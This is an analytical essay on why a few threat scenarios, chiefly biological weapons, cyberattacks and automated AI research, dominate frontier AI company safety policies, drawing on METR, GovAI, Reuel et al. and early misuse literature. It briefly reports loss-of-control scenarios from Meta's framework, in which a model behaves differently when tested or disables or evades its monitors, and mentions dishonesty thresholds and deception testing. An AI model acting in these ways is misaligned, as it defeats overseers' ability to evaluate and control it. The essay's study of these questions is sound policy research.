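# How a few early threat scenarios came to dominate frontier AI safety agendas

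## The claim and the background to it

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks in almost every field, so they could also do harm in many ways. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Many entries overlap because the lists use different words for the same concern, but even the condensed version on the database's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative), has 24 subdomains, from privacy violations to weapons.

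Most large developers build their strictest safety policies around two or three threat scenarios. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies and finds that the most common dangers in their policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, one of the twelve, wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it was "striking" that every framework from a frontier laboratory refers to biological risk, since language models are generalists and other security threats could have come first. The one exception in METR's comparison is Cohere, whose policy deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. Since a different list is possible, the question is why nearly all developers settled on the same one.

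### Who does the testing

The lists appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which companies publish which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set level. The first came out in 2023, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write one. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether it could do, or help with, a specified harmful task. They also use red teaming, in which experts probe the model for harmful behaviour before others find it.

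Governments have their own testers, the AI safety institutes. The British and American ones changed their names in 2025 to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic voluntarily lets both test its models before release.

Independent evaluators supply many of the tests and some of the ideas. METR, a research organisation, introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, designed the virology test that Anthropic uses. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lists a set of biology tests that draws on SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific and FutureHouse. Think tanks such as RAND have made their own assessments of biological risk. Foundations and other non-profits pay for some of the outside research. Sentinel Bio, which works on preventing pandemics, and Anthropic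 backed a laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These bodies share a vocabulary. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Policy documents usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, although most of the argument concerns biological weapons.

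### A novice and a biological weapon

Each entry on a list is based on at least one threat scenario, a description of how an AI capability could lead to harm, including who acts, what the model contributes and what damage follows. The best-known scenario involves a novice who wants a biological weapon.

The actor has some scientific education but no specialist training. Anthropic's framework refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's refers to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Such a person could always search the internet. According to Anthropic, the model adds guidance through contradictory and misleading material, some of the know-how that experts rarely write down, and interactive help when something goes wrong.

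The novice still has a lot to do. Anthropic mentions obtaining materials, learning the manual skills of laboratory work, and persisting long enough to finish. A novice who fails at any of these gets no use from the model's advice, but one who succeeds at all of them could do very great harm, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Documents differ on how much harm counts as "catastrophic". *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, while Britain's National Risk Register sets it at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds.

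Testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools otherwise available, usually the internet. Companies differ on which tools count as otherwise available. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic uses a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. Meta includes other companies' frontier models, so a model no better than its competitors gives no uplift by that measure, even if it would have given a lot in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum described these differences in a 2025 report and warned that moving baselines permit "risk creep", in which each model adds too little risk to cross a threshold but the total still grows.

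Developers also consider actors other than the novice. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes, and Meta's scenarios include skilled, well-funded groups. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, raise a further worry that experts could use them to design new biological agents. The developer G42 noted in its framework that there is less research on evaluating these tools. A policy that lists "biological weapons" may therefore cover several scenarios while its tests concentrate on one of them.

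### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who find the list suspicious tend to make three claims at once: that a few scenarios dominate, that they dominate for reasons other than the size of the danger, and that their dominance led people to neglect other risks. Each claim could be true even if the next were false.

Dominance is the easiest part of the claim to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that they concentrate on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has yet identified. But a framework is only part of a company's safety work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers have broader policies for ordinary risks, and Anthropic reports considerable spending on tracking fraud, malware and influence operations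 on its own platform. A few scenarios can therefore dominate the documents companies use to decide whether to release a model without accounting for most of their spending on safety staff.

The claim about causes is harder to assess, partly because "the size of the danger" combines likelihood with consequence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, describes dangerous capabilities as a low-probability, high-impact risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) adds that biological misuse, unlike fraud and cyberattacks, has not yet produced frequent incidents. A ranking by size will therefore put pandemics first if it is based on the worst case, and fraud first if it is based on the number of incidents. So the lack of past attacks does not by itself show that developers chose their priorities for reasons other than the size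 of the danger.

The claim that other risks were neglected implies that discrimination, fraud or manipulation would have received more attention if biological weapons had received less. That may be true where risks compete for the same testers or the same hour of a minister's time. It is less obvious that money for a virologist's salary would otherwise have gone to those risks. Attention to one danger can even create procedures that are later used for others. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) records that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies always to consider four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published to show how the company's practices align with that code and with Californian law, has headings for manipulation and loss of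 control, though the company's older framework remains the foundation.

### Severity, funding and advocacy

Companies say they chose the risks on the list for their severity. The Frontier Model Forum gives four criteria for including a risk: the model must add danger beyond existing tools, the damage must be large, there must be a credible path to it, and it must come too fast or be too permanent for a response afterwards. A pandemic meets the last criterion far better than a slow decline in the quality of public debate does. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists similar criteria but also requires a risk to be "measurable". Whether a risk is measurable depends on the state of the tests, so even an enormous danger can fail this requirement.

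A second explanation is funding. Donors decide which researchers can work full time on which danger, and those researchers then write the papers, build the tests and advise the officials. Much of this argument concerns effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to causes judged to do the most good, including the prevention of global catastrophes. In this case, funding is hard to separate from severity. If donors backed work on pandemics because they expected pandemics to kill the most people, then they chose the threat for its severity, and their money helped bring it into policy. Funding competes with severity as an explanation only if the donors judged badly, or if equally grave dangers stayed off the agenda because nobody funded work on them.

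Grants create expertise, while advocates (campaigners, scientists, company executives) use testimony, open letters, private briefings or vivid demonstrations to persuade people who already hold power. A well-funded field can lack the considerable political influence that a single executive, with no grant, can have at a hearing.

### Legibility

Legibility here means how easily an institution can define, measure and act on a problem with the categories and staff it already has. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify what they govern to tax, count and control it. He compared the results to "abridged maps" that show only what interests the official.

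Scott's example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony reduced the forest to one figure, the yearly revenue from its timber. They left fodder, medicinal bark, game and the villagers' firewood out of the accounts. Foresters then planted woods to suit the accounts, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century. Then the soil became depleted, and disease and storms did far more damage than they had in mixed woodland. Scott added in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, that large firms simplify in the same way, except that for them the simplification has to be profitable.

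In AI testing, the equivalent of timber would be a danger that already has an official category, recognised experts and a test that yields a score. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to saying this when it observes that the risks in safety frameworks are well suited to the methods of safety engineering because jurisdictions generally recognise them and some already fall under international law. But Scott did not object to simplification as such, and called it as vital to public welfare as to despotism. A danger that is easy to classify and measure may also be the gravest one.

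### Path dependence

Path dependence is the tendency of an early choice to persist because later work is built on it. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave the standard example. Early typewriters jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession, so their inventor rearranged the letters to reduce the clashes. Around 1880, little more than 5,000 machines with this layout existed in the United States, and rival designs had eliminated the jamming. Then touch typing arrived, and it was based on the QWERTY layout from the start. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and people learning to type wanted to be employable. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not change their habits, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY.

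Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, brought a strict form of the idea into political science, in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely because switching becomes harder. He illustrated it with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Almost any final mixture is possible at the start, and the early draws largely determine which one emerges.

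Pierson took from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. All four plausibly apply to safety tests. A good virology test is expensive to write, testers improve with practice, scores are more useful when competitors report the same test, and a company that expects regulators to ask for the test has reason to start early. Pierson also thought politics was more prone to lock-in than markets, because competition corrects mistakes less reliably in politics and institutions favour the status quo.

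Critics of the keyboard story dispute that the wrong standard won. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments and the history of competition between keyboards and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also treat its supposed inefficiency as a misconception that David's article helped to spread. David later argued, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Similarly, a list of AI dangers could persist because of its early start and still be the right list.

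### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Dates | Documents | Rival risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A danger joins when evidence of its scale appears and leaves when that evidence weakens | Comparisons of likelihood and damage, with the same criteria for every candidate | Equally grave dangers get equal attention, including those that are hard to test |
| Funding | Grants come before the papers, tests and policies | Authors, advisers and cited studies share funders | A danger rises once a large donor takes it up |
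| Advocacy | Changes follow letters, hearings and publicised demonstrations | Phrases and examples from briefings recur | Dangers without organised spokespeople fade, even with good evidence |
| Legibility | A danger joins once a test or official category exists | Older categories such as CBRN, and measurable thresholds | Diffuse harms drop out, or shrink to the part a test can cover |
| Path dependence | The earliest lists matter most and later evidence changes little | Later texts cite and copy earlier ones | New dangers join the old entries and seldom replace them |

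Path dependence explains why a list of threats lasts but not how it began, so one of the other four explanations must account for the first entries. The explanations can be compared where their predictions differ, such as for a danger that experts rate as highly as biological weapons but cannot easily test, or a threat that stays on the list after the evidence for it has weakened.

Company documents contain little written comparison of dangers, which is a difficulty for the view that a few scenarios dominate because they are the most severe. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and found thresholds that rest on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. This is weak evidence against the severity explanation, though, because frontier AI has no long accident record from which to calculate probabilities, and a company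 can rank dangers sincerely without numbers. The European code also favors legible threats, whatever a company's motives, because it requires the risk levels that companies define to be measurable.

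## What company safety policies and test reports cover

The quickest way to check whether a few scenarios dominate is to count the risks in company policies. METR's December 2025 comparison lists the threats that each of twelve policies covers and quotes the passages that set capability thresholds. Threats and thresholds are both worth counting, because a company can name a danger without deciding what model capability would make it act.

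| Risk | Policies that name it (of 12) | Policies that state a level of ability or a test score |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | 9 |
| Cyberattacks | 10 (11 with Cohere's entry for malware) | 7 |
| Chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 6 | 4 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 |
| Loss of control, including misalignment and self-replication | 4 | 3 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 1 |
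| Discrimination | 2 | 0 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | 0 |

A few scenarios dominate company safety policies and test reports. Biological weapons are the most common in both, followed closely by cyberattacks. Only half of the policies cover automated AI research, but no other risk outside weapons and cyberattacks appears in more of them. Only Google and NVIDIA name manipulation, and only NVIDIA and Cohere name discrimination.

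If a policy that sets thresholds is counted as covering only the risks that have one, coverage of cyberattacks falls more than coverage of biology. Anthropic's policy at the time named cyber operations but set no threshold for them. The company planned to study whether it needed one before deciding, partly because the same skills help defenders. xAI's policy sets unequal requirements for the risks it lists. For biology and chemistry, xAI built a set of restricted questions with SecureBio and releases a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of them. For loss of control, it accepts a model that is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. For cyberattacks, it relied on its basic refusal policy because outside testers had found its models weaker than human professionals.

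The category CBRN also obscures a gap, since only half of the policies extend to radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI puts these among its "research categories", which are for dangers that it cannot yet measure rigorously or that do not cause severe harm directly. If companies set priorities only by the scale of the worst outcome, they would give nuclear weapons the same priority as biological ones. There may be a good reason why they do not, since the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material, which no chatbot can supply. That reason concerns how much a model contributes to the threat, rather than how severe the threat is.

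Headings can also hide threats that a policy covers. Fraud has no row in the table, yet one of the three "cyber" outcomes in Meta's policy is widespread economic damage from automated scams. Counting the named threats also gives them equal weight, while companies treat some as more serious than others. In the version of Google's policy that METR compared, automated AI research gets the strictest protection against model theft, at security levels 3 and 4, while biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all get level 2.

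Eleven of the twelve policies agree, but the companies did not work out their lists independently. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's 2023 policy as the first of its kind and counts eleven companies that have since adopted similar ones. Later companies may have copied the list because they agreed with it, but the eleven policies are weaker evidence about the danger than eleven separate risk assessments would be.

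The twelve are also only part of the industry. Twenty companies had made the Seoul promise by December 2025, and METR left out similar documents from IBM and Samsung. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), also outside the twelve, assesses seven areas. It adds areas such as persuasion and manipulation to the same core of cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and uncontrolled AI research.

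### The Cohere exception

Anthropic's statement that every framework refers to biological risk and METR's table, which shows none for Cohere, are both correct because they count different things. Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) mentions biorisk twice, both times while discussing other companies' practice of setting thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, which Cohere does not follow. Cohere argues that the research behind those thresholds is immature. It says that biorisk studies examine access to information but ignore the other steps that lead to an attack, and that they do not systematically compare language models with the internet. In support, it links to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which Cohere researchers co-wrote. Anthropic has since run planning trials in which the control group had only the internet. These address the second objection better than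 the first.

All twelve companies mention biological risk, and eleven commit to managing it. The number of commitments matters more here, because a company that mentions a danger to question the evidence for it has not put that danger on its agenda.

Cohere sells to businesses, and it rates four harms by their likelihood and severity in that setting. Discriminatory outcomes, such as a biased summary of a job applicant's CV, rate high on both, and insecure code rates medium to high. Child sexual exploitation and malware rate high or very high on severity but low on likelihood, because employers control how staff use their systems. Cohere calls the ratings illustrative and notes that a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

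Cohere concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable, but its list consists of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI started from the worst case and Cohere from its customers' daily work, and they arrived at almost opposite lists. This is evidence against the idea that ease of testing alone determines what companies worry about.

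### Changes in newer versions

At least three of the twelve companies have since replaced the policies that METR compared, and all three still cover biological weapons.

Meta changed its list the most. Its first policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presented this focus as a way to protect national security while promoting innovation. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control, with scenarios in which a model behaves differently under test than in use, or disables or evades the systems that monitor it. This group also includes automated AI research. Meta had previously treated it only as something that might strengthen other capabilities, but the new policy includes a scenario in which AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them.

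Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the areas of the previous version: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. It also adds a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that arise before a model reaches the main thresholds. Google started with areas the framework already covered, defining these levels for CBRN and for AI research and misalignment, and says it may add others.

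Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May, the last of which changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The policy reached version 3.4 in July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

If the headings for manipulation and loss of control in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework also count, the revisions increase the number of policies covering automated AI research from six to seven, loss of control from four to six, and manipulation from two to three. The number covering biological weapons stays at eleven. Companies added new threats without dropping old ones, as path dependence predicts. They would also have done so if the original threats had been the right ones to include and they had later learned of others, so the revisions fit both explanations.

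### Harms that the policies exclude by design

Meta explains why its framework leaves out ordinary harms. The framework includes a risk only if it meets four criteria, and Meta adds that testers must be able to simulate at least one scenario on the path to the outcome. The four criteria are close to those of the Frontier Model Forum, to which Meta belongs, and this is another reason not to treat company lists as independent judgments.

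Hiring discrimination can affect many people and still fall outside a definition that requires damage to be immediate or beyond remedy, because it builds up over many decisions and employers or courts can partly put it right. Meta's list omits it because of this definition, so the omission doesn't show how many people at Meta work on it. Meta writes that harms which unfold gradually or allow a partial remedy "remain serious" and that other processes deal with them. Google likewise leaves other risks to its wider responsibility practices. The counts are therefore most informative about dangers that could qualify as catastrophic, such as nuclear weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The reports that developers publish with their models are better evidence about ordinary harms.

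### Social harms in model reports

The largest study of those reports is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They collected release reports for 186 models, including system cards (developers' descriptions of a model's tests and limits), technical papers and blog posts. They also collected 248 sources from after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They gave a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven social dimensions, where 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. They adapted the scale for environmental and financial costs, where a report might list hardware instead of a test result.

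| Dimension | Release reports with any information (of 186) | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial cost | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

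The middle column counts a report even if it gives a subject only one vague sentence, yet only sensitive content appears in as many as half of the reports. Company reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third-party ones 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method, because a release report scores 0 on a subject it omits, while an outside study is in the collection only because it tested something. In the third-party column, one leaderboard that covers thirty models can produce thirty results, so the 1,388 entries for sensitive content come from fewer than 1,388 studies.

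Release reports also miss evaluations published later. About 13% of the companies' own evaluations in the collection appeared after the model's release. For example, OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model came out.

Environmental reporting fell furthest, from an average score of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The decline in bias reporting is less certain, because its average score fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. The quarterly figures also mix different companies, and the high 2022 figures come from only four models. Comparisons within a single company avoid the problem of mixing companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release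 in the sample. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

The fall in environmental reporting does not fit the legibility explanation well. Energy use and hardware are easier to measure than stereotypes, and developers had already shown that they could report them. Some computing providers will not reveal where their data centres are, which a developer needs to know to work out the environmental impact, but this difficulty also existed in 2022, when reporting was better.

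The environmental score had already dropped to 1.43 by the last quarter of 2022 and 0.75 by the first quarter of 2023, before the first safety frameworks came out in late 2023. This timing makes it harder to attribute the decline in social reporting to the new focus on catastrophic risks. The study also cannot compare the two kinds of work directly, so it does not show whether weapons testing replaced social reporting. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, because those evaluations deal with subjects such as biosecurity.

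### Mentions and effort

Comparing METR's list with the scores from Reuel and colleagues shows that a mention in a safety framework can reveal little about a company's other work. NVIDIA names discrimination in its framework, but its two models in the sample score 0 for bias reporting. Google does not name discrimination, and its fifteen models average 2.0, the best result for bias among the large developers. Cohere, whose framework treats discrimination as central, averages 1.83 over six models. OpenAI averages 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22, both without an entry for discrimination.

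These scores measure disclosure. A company may run tests it never publishes, and Reuel and colleagues did not assess the quality of the published tests. The ideal measure would be the staff time and money each company devotes to each risk, which neither METR nor Reuel and colleagues provide.

Counting tests would be better than counting mentions, but it could mislead in a different way. In Anthropic's biology trials, each participant had up to two days to write a plan, and biodefence experts graded the results. Cohere checks new models for bias with BOLD, a standard set of prompts that software can run and score. A tally would count each test once, though the biology trial costs far more. Page counts could also understate the work on biology, because a company may say little about its biology tests to avoid helping an attacker.

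### Why developers give social reporting low priority

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in autumn 2025: five from for-profit companies, two from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals, showed them the reporting trends, and then asked what might explain those trends. The answers combine first-hand accounts with informed guesses about the rest of the industry.

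Several answers concerned business incentives. A model designer at an American company said evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". The designer also said the company considers bias to a reasonable extent but downplays it in the current political climate. An evaluation developer at a Canadian company thought firms avoid environmental reporting because the subject has become touchy and they don't want to look bad.

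Other interviewees blamed the methods. One academic said that bias depends heavily on context and that no adequate tests for it exist. An evaluator at a French company said that designing new frameworks is extremely time-consuming. Interviewees said that the treatment of data workers receives too little attention and is also hard to measure. Outsiders can do little without information that only the developer holds.

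Sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to measure and because it can damage a company's reputation. A startup employee explained that offensive material becomes easier to define and measure once testers specify the cultural setting. An academic added that companies already manage toxicity as a risk, because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its owner, whereas unequal performance between groups is less likely to do so. The two considerations conflict for environmental impact, where companies seem to have given reputation more weight.

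No interviewee quoted in the paper complained that biological or cyber testing had taken their staff or budget. One person at a non-profit mentioned a shortage of researchers but did not blame other safety work for it. Such competition may still exist, since there were only ten interviews and the researchers did not ask about it directly. But if these accounts are typical, companies stopped environmental reporting for separate reasons, and removing biological weapons from safety frameworks would not by itself bring it back.

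## AI misuse scenarios from 2018 to 2022

Eleven of the twelve company policies commit to managing biological weapons, but the best-known early survey of AI misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), has no scenario about them. The survey, which has 26 authors, drew on a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 of experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It covers only technology that existed, at least as a prototype, or seemed plausible within five years. It leaves out harms that nobody intends, such as mass unemployment or a race between companies that erodes safety.

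### Hacking, drones and propaganda

Brundage and colleagues sorted threats into three domains: digital security (attacks on computer systems), physical security (attacks on people and infrastructure) and political security (surveillance and propaganda). They illustrated each with short stories. In one, criminals learn from an office worker's online profile that she likes model trains, and steal her password with a fake brochure. In another, a gang uses constantly updated ransomware to extort €300 each from tens of millions of people. In a third, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister in Berlin. In a fourth, a police officer confronts a man at work because software has flagged his angry posts and his order of smoke bombs.

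The argument behind these scenarios is mostly about the cost of labour. Spear phishing, or tricking a particular person with a tailored message, takes skilled work because the criminal has to research the victim and write something plausible. Most fraudsters therefore send crude messages to millions of people instead. Software that does the research and writing would let them tailor every message. Similarly, AI could let one person direct many armed drones, or let a government use data it already collects on its citizens but lacks the staff to read.

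Some of the misuse described in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was already happening in a limited form. National intelligence agencies were using social media bots to spread political messages, though many of these bots were controlled by people or automated only in simple ways. The report found no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, and relied instead on demonstrations by security researchers, including a system that wrote personalised tweets with a high click rate. Much of the 2018 list was therefore speculative, like the later lists of catastrophic risks, but it contained different scenarios.

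"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Brundage et al., 2018) warned that AI could give "low-skill individuals" the ability to carry out attacks that used to require expertise. It listed this among its physical threats and gave the example of a self-aiming sniper rifle. The novice scenario in today's safety frameworks has the same structure.

The document mentions biology several times, nearly always as a field whose rules AI researchers might copy. It praises the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to restrict some experiments with recombinant DNA. It also notes that biotechnology researchers routinely assess risks before publication, and calls the dispute over publishing research on more dangerous pathogens a model of healthy discussion. Biological weapons appear only in a list of older technologies with both peaceful and military uses.

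The five-year limit, which ended in February 2023, probably explains much of the omission of biological weapons. In 2017, AI systems could recognise images, play Go and imitate voices, but none could talk a beginner through a laboratory procedure. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the authors thought biological weapons unimportant, and better evidence that they saw no near-term path from AI to such weapons.

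### Who was in the room

Several people who later shaped company policy helped write the 2018 survey. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, went on to co-found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that already gave biosecurity grants. Miles Brundage, the lead author, moved to OpenAI and worked on its release policy. The survey lists its authors in order of contribution, with Clark third, Toner fourth and Amodei last, so it is better evidence of Clark's and Toner's views at the time than of Amodei's.

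People who worried about pandemics also attended the workshop, including the philosopher Toby Ord and a member of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction. The meeting's rules kept individual remarks confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either of them raised biological weapons. But because they attended, the subject's absence cannot be explained by a lack of participants who knew about it.

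### The staged release of GPT-2

A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would withhold the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write a page of coherent prose. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The announcement listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. Clark, Brundage, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, another future co-founder of Anthropic, were among its signatories. It mentioned biotechnology once, alongside cybersecurity, as a field with long experience of debating what to publish.

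OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 about 8% of the full size, then larger ones in May and August. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Many academic language researchers disliked the decision. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai set out the case for release, which he felt had received little careful attention. He also endorsed the 2018 survey's call to bring in experts from other fields. The argument went on for years. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that the staged release had caused debate but some researchers still recommended the method.

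In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full GPT-2 model within a few months unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of the half-size version changed its mind. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model in November with a summary of the results.

Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the half-size one 6.72 and the quarter-size one 6.07. OpenAI took the small gain from the half-size model to the full one as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. That finding applies mainly to the smaller versions, since the public did not have the full model during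 the nine months of observation.

The most telling of the partner studies came from a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. In 2019, its researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the model could then produce propaganda for each. These specialists in terrorism had good reason to start with propaganda. OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 did poorly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water, so a terrorist could do little with its laboratory advice.

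Concerns about misuse stayed much the same as models improved. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent essays and social engineering as examples of misuse. DeepMind's *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) listed 21 risks, and its section on malicious uses covered disinformation, fraud, harmful code and surveillance.

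### Engineered pandemics as a separate worry

Concern about biological terrorism is much older than language models. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. It then turned to chemical weapons, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before any trial, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive.

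Brundage and colleagues held up a scientific dispute over bird flu research as an example to AI researchers. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of this kind of work, often called gain-of-function research, said it helped the world recognise dangerous strains early. Critics feared an accident, or that a reader would deliberately repeat the experiment. An American advisory board first asked the journals to withhold details, then accepted revised papers in 2012. The US government paused funding for some such research from 2014 to 2017.

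Philosophers who studied human extinction also wrote about the same danger. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed a genetically engineered biological agent and a badly programmed superintelligence as separate ways humanity could end. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he gave the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example of true information that can do harm just by spreading. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values.

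Bostrom and Ord influenced many people in effective altruism, some of whom went to work on AI and others on biosecurity. By 2020, this community ranked both AI and pandemics among the greatest dangers, but mostly treated them separately. A chatbot that helps a novice start a pandemic would combine the two, but neither the book nor the paper listed this prominently among its risks.

### Information or hands-on skill

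Whether a chatbot could matter much in such a plot depends on what stops most people from making a biological weapon, which biosecurity researchers were already disputing. A chatbot that explains things well is dangerous if the obstacle is missing information, but it helps less if the obstacle is practical skill.

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) argued in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity: Challenging the "Myths"* that making biological weapons still takes skill. They were responding to claims that cheap DNA synthesis, online genetic sequences and amateur laboratories would soon put such weapons within anyone's reach. They thought these claims overlooked tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how people acquire by working beside someone experienced. They also pointed to the institutions behind successful experiments, such as teams and well-run laboratories, and to the history of bioterrorism.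 Aum Shinrikyo fits their argument well, because it had more resources than most terrorists could hope for and its biological weapons program still failed.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio, argued that the techniques for building viruses from published sequences had spread so widely that thousands of people could already use them. If scientists identified a virus capable of causing a pandemic and published its genome, each of those people could start a pandemic. In his view, the main thing they lacked was the knowledge of which virus to make, so researchers should avoid discovering it.

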